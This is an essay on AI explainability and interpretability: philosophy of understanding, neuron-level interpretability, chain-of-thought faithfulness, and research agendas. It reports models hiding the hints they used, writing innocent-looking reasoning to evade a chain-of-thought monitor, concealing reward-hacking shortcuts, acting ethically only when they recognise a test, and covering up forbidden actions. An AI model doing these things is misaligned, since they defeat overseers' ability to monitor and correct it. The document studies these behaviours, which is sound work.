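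Many philosophers allow falsehoods in our grasp of a whole subject but not in our understanding of why a particular thing happened. In Duncan Pritchard's example, someone who blames vandals for a house fire caused by faulty wiring clearly doesn't understand why the house burned down. Páez answers with an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be strange to deny that the engineer understands the collapse. Páez concludes that this requirement of truth, called factivity, is plausible only in simple cases. But Newton's theory gives the forces on a bridge almost exactly, while the story about vandals names the wrong cause. The bridge example therefore shows only that we can tolerate small errors of description, not that we can tolerate a wrong cause.

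Part of Páez's 2019 argument is also out of date. He held that nobody can trace a network's successes and failures to particular paths through its hidden layers, and he pointed to the role of chance in training. But the weights are fixed once training ends, however much chance went into them, and researchers have since traced some predictions through the middle of a model, including Claude 3.5 Haiku's steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The better argument for simplification is that true explanations exist, but the complete ones are too long to follow.

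Páez wants a proxy, such as a decision tree that imitates the network, to fit the network as closely as possible. Its users must know where it fails and be able to follow it. For him, feeling that they understand is not enough. He found that researchers had hardly studied what people can follow. In one of the few experiments, on credit decisions, people did better with tables than with trees or written rules, but the only participants were 51 business students.

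Páez also thinks that relating inputs to outputs is not enough. An alarm clock beeps because its owner set it for that time and because a circuit has closed. Someone who knows only a network's purpose and its pattern of decisions is like someone who knows only that the owner set the alarm. Páez compares relying on this knowledge to trusting an oracle. People cannot use it to foresee that a pattern in past data will fail in new data, and it does not help them assign blame for a harmful decision.

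Páez therefore prefers proxies to methods like LIME, which use only how the output changes with the input. But a decision tree fitted to a network's outputs doesn't describe the network's internal workings either. The network may have no steps that match the tree's branches, just as the lender's model had no step that used postcodes. Proxies give the understanding Páez wants only if someone also checks them against what happens inside the network.

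Will Fleisher defends these methods more directly in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. Critics object that a surrogate works quite differently from the network it imitates, so it can only rationalise the network's decisions. Fleisher replies that idealised models in science also misrepresent their targets and still give genuine understanding. The ideal gas model, for instance, treats molecules as points that exert no forces on one another. No gas is like that, but the model helps people understand why halving a gas's volume roughly doubles its pressure.

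The comparison with the ideal gas model fits some explanations of networks better than others. Real gases consist of moving molecules that hit the walls of their container, so the model keeps the main part of the mechanism and drops the details. The account of the addition network does the same when it treats neurons as pure waves. A LIME surrogate keeps none of the network's mechanism. It may still show correctly how the output depends on the words in a message, but in that case it is a simplified description of the network's behaviour.

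John Zerilli thinks an explanation that gives reasons may be all we should ask for. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, he points out that we explain what people do by their beliefs and desires and rarely ask about their neurons. If a judge refuses bail because the defendant has fled before, a scan of the judge's brain would not help the defendant's lawyer. Zerilli argues that, for similar purposes, reasons can explain a machine's decision better than its computation does.

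Reasons explain a decision only if the decision depends on them. We would stop believing the judge's reason if defendants who had never fled were refused bail just as often. Similarly, the lender's model would refuse the same applicant in any postcode, so "Her postcode is in the low band" does not explain the refusal. We can check this by changing the postcode and running the model again, without knowing how it computes its decisions. Zerilli's position therefore excludes reasons that fit the decisions but don't affect them.

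Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* similarly argues that scientists can learn from explanations constructed after training, without knowing the whole mechanism, as long as they treat the explanations as approximations and test them against evidence. The descriptions that led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data were useful in this way even though some of their details were invented, because the researchers could inspect the data to see whether it was faulty.

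### When a simplification deceives

Craver argues that idealisation doesn't make the real mechanism unnecessary, because an idealised model has to depart from something. A frictionless plane is an idealisation only because real planes have friction, and a cylindrical nerve fibre is one only because real fibres are less regular. This doesn't make simplification wrong, but people who know nothing about how a network works inside can't tell whether an account of its steps is an idealisation or a mistake.

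Tim Räz argues that losing factivity threatens objectivity. Two people may each feel that they understand the lender's model, one through income and the other through postcodes, but they can't tell from that feeling which of them is right. Páez says he wants objective understanding, and the subway map suggests a way to keep it, since a map with a missing station is wrong regardless of how passengers feel. But the map works because everyone knows which features passengers need, whereas someone has to decide which features an explanation of AI must get right.

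In *SIDEs* ("separating idealization from deceptive explanations"), Emily Sullivan proposes a way to distinguish acceptable distortions from deceptive ones. She rejects Rudin's argument that explanations of opaque models are unacceptable because they must be wrong, since scientists routinely distort things on purpose. On her account, a distortion can be part of a successful idealisation if it helps the explanation do its job; otherwise, the explanation may deceive. By this standard she finds failures in the leading methods for ranking the importance of inputs, and in counterfactual explanations, which identify a change to an input that would have altered the decision.

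To explain the model's decision on Ana's loan application, SHAP combines her income with debts from other people's records, and some of the resulting applicants could hardly exist. This distortion helps an auditor who wants to know which inputs the model relies on, because income and debts may rise and fall together in real records, while the invented records vary them separately. It looks like a successful idealisation by Sullivan's standard.

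If Ana wants to know how to improve her chances, the same distortion misleads her. SHAP attributes 35 percentage points to her income, but that figure is an average over two orders of counting, not the effect of a pay rise. A pay rise might also let her reduce her debts, a link that SHAP's invented applicants don't reflect. If the lender is dishonest, the distortion is a problem even for the auditor, because Slack and colleagues built classifiers that detected an audit by recognizing how odd the invented records were. So whether a method passes the test depends on its purpose, and sometimes on the honesty of whoever built the model.

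### How precise, and by what measure

If we accept some error in an explanation, we have to decide how much and what kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that anyone who interprets a network has to choose both a scale of precision and a way to measure it. An invented example shows why the measure matters.

Suppose part of a network computes the score 10a + 3b + c, where a, b and c are each +1 or −1 and all eight combinations are equally common. An alarm sounds when the score is above 13.5, which happens only when all three are +1 and the score is 14. We can describe the score with one, two or three terms:

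| Description | Terms | Share of the score's variance captured | Alarms predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a | 1 | 91% | None |
| 10a + 3b | 2 | 99% | None |
| 10a + 3b + c | 3 | 100% | All |

The variance is 100 + 9 + 1 = 110, so the two-term description captures 109/110 of it. But the highest score it ever gives is 13, so anyone using it would expect the alarm never to sound. Counting correct predictions wouldn't reveal much of a problem either, because "no alarm" is right in seven cases out of eight. Two terms are enough if we care about typical scores, but not if we care about alarms.

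Researchers face the same choice with language models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons a model needs at any one moment. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), they used a model that sends each token, or piece of text, to a few of its many sub-networks. They kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-networks and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. An explanation of the model could apparently leave out more than nine-tenths of these neurons for any given token and lose little.

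inneratom-ai then allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss for 23 open models, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of ordinary design, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token went up, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Larger models look simpler if we measure the share and more complicated if we measure the number. For someone who has to read an explanation neuron by neuron, the number is what counts.

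The loss can also make a large error look small. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, notes that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing the loss takes far more training when it is already low. He therefore measures the damage in training compute. He estimated that replacing one layer's activations with a reconstruction from the sparse autoencoders of 2024 usually made the model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda replied that this seemed true, but that the conversion to compute is hard to do accurately.

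All these figures are averages over some collection of text, so they depend on which text is chosen. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one of the original reasons for studying networks' internals was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. If such behaviour is rare, like the alarm in the example, a simplified account could fit ordinary text almost perfectly and still omit the neurons that produce that behaviour.

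### Whether people can understand networks at all

Simplification helps only if a network's workings have a simpler form that people can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption that such a form exists the principle of explanatory optimism. Roughly, it holds that people can understand the explanations that networks contain. They present the principle as a conjecture that must be true for mechanistic interpretability to succeed.

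The conjecture could fail if networks use concepts that no human can grasp. Training rewards a network for getting its examples right, and a concept can help with this even if people have no word for it and could never learn it. An explanation that uses such concepts might be short and perfectly accurate but still impossible for us to understand.

It would be hard to know that a network's accurate explanation was too complex to understand. Networks that perform modular multiplication, for example, seemed messy until someone analysed them with a more suitable set of waves. Failure to understand a network may always be due to using the wrong tools. Explanatory optimism is therefore difficult to refute, so the fact that nobody has refuted it is little evidence for it.

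Optimism could also be wrong even if every part of a network had a familiar meaning, because the parts could combine in too many ways for anyone to follow. Each step in the list of Llama's weights is a multiplication or an addition that a child could do, and the list is unintelligible only because it has so many steps.

### Are networks "already clean"?

For several years, most interpretability researchers thought that studying single neurons was a poor way to find familiar meanings. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated ones. If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them, which is why they built sparse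 autoencoders.

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its evidence. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped establish the older view. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the famous neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, the neuron has one meaning, and other V-shaped things should also activate it.

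Cammarata also reconsiders the circuit that he and Chris Olah used to introduce superposition, in which a car detector seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature this way so that later neurons could recover it. He now reports that no later neuron recovers it, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right form.

His new evidence comes from retraining and from recent models. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost none of the neurons in its last layer interpretable. In a version retrained with newer design features but the same size and training data, he finds that 99% to 100% of them are interpretable. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They estimate that about 90% of these halves have one main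 function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

Whether a neuron has one job or several depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks that neurons acquire new meanings by extending old ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", in which "i" is never followed directly by "y". Its history connects these meanings, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call them unrelated. There is also a risk of grouping unrelated meanings into one job, since an ingenious person can find a connection between almost any two things. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on the thresholds, and treats them as a rough guide.

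One way to guard against invented connections is to require a description to predict when the neuron will be active. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, report in the technical companion to the essay that short descriptions are enough to make these predictions. Another way is to examine how a neuron affects the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but their answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. An automatically generated description of when the neuron is active did not mention the name.

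Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata, but a neuron could still contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another. They also found that although most of the neurons involved in a fact represent something related to it, making a model get the fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons.

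The critics cited by *Media Monitor* mostly doubt how much follows from readable neurons. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it makes the underlying problems no easier. The companion paper and the work by Shone and Dunlap, which both appeared in November, have somewhat weakened his first complaint. His second still stands, because a list of what each neuron does does not yet explain how the neurons work together. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and complained that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field.

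Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right because they measure different things. Cammarata counts the neurons whose main function someone can name, while Hilton estimates how much of the models' workings anyone understands. If thousands of neurons acting together produced an answer, a person could name the function of every neuron and still be unable to say why the model gave that answer.

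If Cammarata is right, concepts that no human can grasp are a smaller obstacle to explanation than they seemed, at least in the models he and his colleagues have examined. The unexplained neurons might still represent such concepts, and a familiar label might fit a strange concept well enough to hide it. His findings do less to resolve the problem that an accurate explanation may be too long to understand. A short explanation of a model's behaviour would have to describe combinations of neurons, and he considers it an open question how much those combinations matter.

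## Explanations that language models give of themselves

A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer is usually short and easy to follow, but it may be false. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

The attribution graph shows a different method, which *Circuit Tracing* first described. Two paths run at the same time. One estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other determines the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

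To find out what these features respond to, the researchers recorded their activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume number is the number of years since 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. Only the last digit changed, as expected if another path supplies the other digits.

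The two paths explain how the model produced 95. Carrying the 1 explains why 95 is the right answer, and someone who knows only that method will correctly predict the model's answer. But the model's reply also describes steps that the researchers found no sign of. They found the same two paths when they traced the conversation in which the model gave its account. The reply is therefore a false mechanism-describing explanation, like Jon's lecture on black holes.

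Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but it learned to add through adjustments to its weights, so its explanations need not match how it adds.

### Three roles for written reasoning

Because the model described carrying the 1 after it had answered, the description can't have helped produce the answer. Many models now write out their reasoning first, in what researchers call a chain of thought. A language model produces one token per run, and each token becomes part of the input to later runs, so reasoning written before an answer can affect it. Such text can play three roles:

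- It can describe a computation that takes place elsewhere, in the activations.
- It can be part of the computation, by holding results that the model uses later.
- It can justify the answer to a reader, whatever led the model to it.

One text can play several of these roles. Researchers edit the text to test whether it is part of the computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is 13 cm and adds the three lengths to get 30. Suppose a researcher changes the 13 to 16 and lets the model continue. If it answers 33, it took the number from the text.

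An answer of 30 would be harder to interpret. The model may never have relied on the written number, or it may have read the number, detected the error and corrected it. The edit may also have caused it to switch to another route, as GPT-2 did when researchers disabled its name-mover heads. Models sometimes correct their own written mistakes without acknowledging them. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought that gives a triangle's third side as 16 and later adds 13 instead.

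Deleting the text is a cruder test, because accuracy may drop when the model loses the extra runs it made while writing, even if it didn't need the words. On some tasks, models can learn to do better by writing meaningless dots before they answer.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) edited the mathematical reasoning given to 13 models. Inserting arithmetic errors reduced small models' accuracy by 50% to 60%, while adding unnecessary steps reduced it by at most 6%. The small models evidently used the numbers in the text. Larger models lost less accuracy from the errors, either because they relied less on the text or because they were better at correcting it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length were mostly robust to such edits. But the edits changed how efficiently they reasoned, so the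 text influenced them somewhat.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) mentions the objection that existing faithfulness tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. The objection is partly right. Editing a chain of thought can show that the answer depends on the text, but not why the model wrote that text.

In another case from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It can't work out that cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but according to the attribution graph, it had got this number by dividing the user's answer by 5. Suppressing the features for "4" or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8, and when the researchers suggested other answers, its reasoning led to those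 instead.

If someone had changed the 0.8 in the text, the final answer would probably have changed, so the text would have passed the editing test. But the text was also a justification, because the number was chosen to fit the user's answer but presented as the result of a calculation. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model really computing the square root of 64, as it wrote, and wrong suggestions did not change its final answer.

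### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can ask a model the same questions with and without a hint that suggests an answer, pick out the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. They do not need access to the network's activations to do this.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ran an early experiment of this type on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. The models then often chose that position on later questions where it was wrong. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that the models never mentioned the pattern in their chains of thought, but argued for whichever option they had chosen.

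In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave newer models hints that pointed to wrong answers (*Reasoning for No Reason*). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a separate study by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked the same reasoning training. The difference between the two DeepSeek-R1 figures suggests that the rate depends heavily on the kind of hint.

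The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on the classifier used. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested reasoning models with publicly available weights. They acknowledged the hints 69.7% of the time according to one automatic classifier and 82.6% according to another. Both rates are well above those of Chen and colleagues, but it is risky to treat the difference as progress when two classifiers differ by 13 points on the same text.

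The models often acknowledged a hint in their reasoning but left it out of their answer to the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this pattern further. Someone who sees only the answer may therefore get a justification that omits the real influence, even when the reasoning names it.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary yes-or-no questions. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, and supports it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better, though not perfectly.

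### Whether a chain of thought explains the answer

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not enough to explain how a model reached its answer. They call a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on those steps, and the steps include all the relevant causes. The first condition fails when the model corrects an error without saying so, and the third fails when the model uses a hint without mentioning it.

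"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" suggests that a model's stated reasoning can differ from its computation partly because of how networks are built. To divide 24 by 3, a network may recall the answer, recognise a multiple of 8 and calculate, all at once, but its text can only give one step after another. The paper also warns of misplaced trust in these explanations. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret models, including 16 of the 42 papers on medicine.

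Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test classifies incomplete explanations as unfaithful, when turning a parallel computation into a sequence of sentences always loses some information. On questions that require a model to combine several facts, many of the chains of thought that the hint test marked as unfaithful passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them in some models. In the later version of the paper, they also found that models mentioned hints much more often when they had a larger reasoning budget.

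An omission is not always a falsehood, and Barez and colleagues don't demand that a chain of thought match the internal computation one to one. But if a hint decided the answer, a text that presents a derivation as the reason gives a false account of why the model chose that option.

Following a hint takes hardly any reasoning, however, so hint experiments test models on tasks where they least need to write out their reasoning. When a problem requires more successive steps than a network can complete in one run, the model has to carry some intermediate results in the text it writes. A reader has a good chance of finding them there, although the model might write them in a form that people misread. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought gives partial transparency when the answer depends on it. In a 2025 post for the evaluation organisation METR, Von Arx, Deng and colleagues likewise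 argued that chains of thought can be highly informative despite being "unfaithful".

This argument is weaker if a network can take more steps without writing them out. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique for reasoning outside the usual written sequence.

### A penalty that changed the text

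Training can also weaken the connection between what a model writes and what it does. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which the training reward depended partly on a monitor that read the chain of thought. The models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies.

Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended) also acted on the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any released model, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

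Over the course of training, open talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. Someone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the problem had shrunk. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

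Penalising the model for discussing shortcuts made it mention them less often but did not stop it from taking them, which suggests that it did not need to discuss a shortcut in order to take it. The text was still informative at the end of the run, when the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. But the researchers could detect the change in how much the text revealed only by comparing it with the solutions. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

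A model's chain of thought may not describe the process that produced its answer, even if it did so earlier in training or if a similar model's chain of thought does.

### Reports of internal states

A model can correctly describe its own internal steps without having detected them. For example, a model whose training text included the research on Claude 3.5 Haiku might correctly state that it adds numbers by estimating the sum and computing the last digit separately, just as a person can correctly describe the retina after reading about it.

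The statement must also depend on an internal state to be a report of it. Researchers could test this by replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 and asking the model how it got its answer. The statement should change if it depends on the feature, but a model reciting the school method from the numbers in the question would still describe adding 6 and 9.

Some statements that models make about themselves depend on internal states. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude that makes it reply by default that it doesn't have enough information. When a question names someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress this circuit and the model answers. The model declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, the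 model consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

So the model's reply that it doesn't know varies with something inside it, while its account of carrying the 1 apparently does not. But the features can also respond to a name that the model recognises but knows nothing else about, and the model then makes something up. The reply is therefore closer to a sign that a name is unfamiliar than to a report on what the model knows. It also doesn't describe a mechanism, because it doesn't mention the circuit or what suppresses it.

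A model may also fail to report a state that strongly affects its behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Claude that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One supposed bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. When the team suppressed features related to the biases, the probability that the model would add such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

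The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked. That doesn't show that it couldn't detect the goal, because its training had penalised it for mentioning the biases.

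## What interpretability research should aim for

A model's explanation of its behaviour can leave out what caused it, so researchers also look for evidence inside the network. They disagree about how much of the mechanism they need to recover. Some want as much as possible, and some want only enough to solve a particular problem. Others think circuits are the wrong thing to study.

### The rival programmes

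In a 2021 paper that testingthewaters quotes, Elhage and colleagues compared the search for mechanisms to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped the search might even help researchers anticipate safety problems in powerful models that did not yet exist.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would very probably reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power. He bet that the field would develop one within 5 to 10 years, and said Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. His main argument is that without knowing how a model works, nobody can predict its behaviour well enough to rule out harm. Behavioural tests are an unreliable way to detect deceit, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find out. He also hopes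 that seeing inside a model would let researchers systematically block "jailbreaks", prompts that get it to break its rules. At present people discover these only by trying them.

Hendrycks and Hiscott objected a month later in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They think understanding a large model through its neurons and circuits is as hopeless as forecasting the weather by following molecules. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture what they do, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation therefore has to leave out unusual cases, where the dangers often lie. They also point to the field's record, citing a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla in which researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task. Those components did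 worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or weaken these patterns, for instance to make a model more honest.

The argument from size counts against a short explanation of a whole model, but not against a short explanation of one behaviour. A summary of higher-level patterns would also leave out unusual cases. Williams and colleagues deny that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist, because a mechanism can have both large and small parts. A pattern across thousands of neurons can be part of a mechanism if researchers find out what produces it and what it affects. If they know only that strengthening the pattern makes the model more honest, they can control the behaviour but can't explain how it arises.

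In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind announced a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, but their progress was disappointing. Sparse autoencoders left errors that did not seem to be shrinking, and networks compensated for the parts researchers switched off. Most tools also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, that of large models that reason at length and act as agents. The team now chooses a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, finds a "proxy task" (a measurable stand-in for that goal on today's models), and tries the simplest methods first. For example, if the goal is to find hidden aims in future models, the proxy task might be to find an aim that researchers deliberately trained into a current model.

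Nanda and his team still regard complete reverse-engineering as one of several approaches worth trying. They think networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main influences on behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. They are willing to leave the tail unexplained, although Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect trouble there.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Amodei's company, Anthropic, has since moved in a similar direction. Its interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team now favours work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with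 new research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

One reason is that reading what models write may become less effective for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also mentions that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigators need to know what led to this. The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape later models.

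These are reasons to look inside models, but not to recover every mechanism. The team's Jacobian lens, for example, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. A Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change in each activation would change each later value, and the lens averages these tables over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that mostly discards groups of activations that give poor readings. It finds intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably, but a list of these values doesn't yet explain how the model gets from one to the next.

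Neither team's decision shows that the ambitious programme is impossible. Africa (2026) remarks in *David Africa's Shortform* that if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main job, understanding a whole network may be much more tractable than people assumed.

### Do mechanisms predict better in new conditions?

Craver holds that knowing a system's mechanism lets people answer more questions about how it will behave when conditions change. Google DeepMind's researchers tested a related idea with probes. A linear probe reads a property from the whole list of activations h by computing

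score = w·h + b

where training on labelled examples sets w and b. The alternative passes h through a sparse autoencoder first and gives weight to only a few of the resulting features:

score = Σ wᵢfᵢ + b

A person can look up what those few features respond to and see roughly what the probe relies on. The researchers expected this to make the probe more robust on data unlike its training data, but it mostly didn't. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in what users write. The Google DeepMind team announced in March 2025 that it was giving this research lower priority. It also mentions a contrary result from Nguyen and colleagues, who found sparse autoencoders better for detecting personal information, although they did worse on English-only data.

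This is good evidence against the idea that readable features make a classifier robust, but it reveals little about mechanisms. Both probes pick up a correlation between activations and a label without showing how the network uses the information. Google DeepMind similarly says elsewhere in the post that sparse autoencoders are about representations rather than mechanisms.

The postcode rule for the lender's model failed when postcodes and incomes were no longer correlated. A rule based on income would have kept matching every decision because the model's decisions depended on income, even if the rule didn't describe any of the steps inside the model. So for an explanation to stay accurate on a new mix of familiar inputs, it may be enough to identify what the output depends on.

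The case for mechanisms is stronger when the change is to the network itself. If a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should stop it refusing, and it does. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, a word for models with this direction removed. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. In both cases, knowing some of the causes inside the network helped predict the effect of changing it, even without knowing the whole mechanism.

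*The limited upside of interpretability* argues that fine detail will probably never help much with predicting a powerful AI's behaviour. There may be no faster way to find out how a complex agent will interact with its environment than to run it. Coarse models have a realistic chance of predicting a limited range of things well in new conditions. The argument seems plausible for long interactions, but it doesn't favour fitted regularities over mechanisms, because a coarse model can also describe causes.

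### Is usefulness easier to measure?

Nanda and his team base their case for proxy tasks partly on their own mistakes. For much of 2024, they tried to make sparse autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately with fewer active features. The figures improved, but it was unclear how small the error had to be or what reducing it would make possible. They learned far more from testing the autoencoders on tasks such as classification.

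Researchers can measure some kinds of progress on mechanisms. They score a proposed algorithm by how often it predicts the effect of swapping activations, and Google DeepMind accepts a successful prediction about an intervention as a proxy task. But researchers can't measure how much of a large network's mechanism they have found, because they would need to know the whole mechanism to work out the share.

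A high score on a proxy task can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test of such admissions but fail on strategic deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that methods for looking inside a network take a lot of resources and have to compete with baseline methods that don't look inside and need far fewer. Work then continues only if it beats those baselines, whether or not it produced any understanding.

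A case that Google DeepMind presents as a success shows how much can depend on knowing why a tool works. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team used one pair of contrasting prompts to construct a steering vector v for awareness of being tested, and subtracted it from the model's activations h:

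h → h − αv

Here α sets the strength. The model then misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

If v carries awareness of testing and nothing else that matters, the 8% is a better estimate of how the model would behave when it thinks nobody is testing it. But v might also include something related to misbehaviour, and subtracting it could then have caused the misbehaviour it seemed to uncover. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but thinks it didn't happen here. The proxy task can't show which is true, because the model stops mentioning tests either way. Several other vectors also stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to blackmail anyone, so researchers needed another basis for choosing among the vectors.

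Hewitt (2026) gives a further reason for caution in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. He trained a single vector that steers for four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. He also produced two vectors that each steer for one task but steer for an unrelated task when added together. Testing either kind of vector in only one way would not have revealed what else it could do.

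A tool may keep working on new models even if nobody knows why it works. The sailors' tide predictions kept working because the tides kept behaving the same way, but Google DeepMind expects future models to be qualitatively different from today's. If researchers know why a tool works, they can check whether the reason still holds in a new model. Otherwise they have to test the tool again, which is difficult for hidden deception because they need cases where the right answer is known.

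A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that planning for impact steers people away from important science, since nobody could have predicted what Newton's or Darwin's work would be good for. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue it, but expects that too many researchers will choose it anyway because they enjoy it.

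Much of this disagreement is about different uses of an explanation.

### Detecting a known problem

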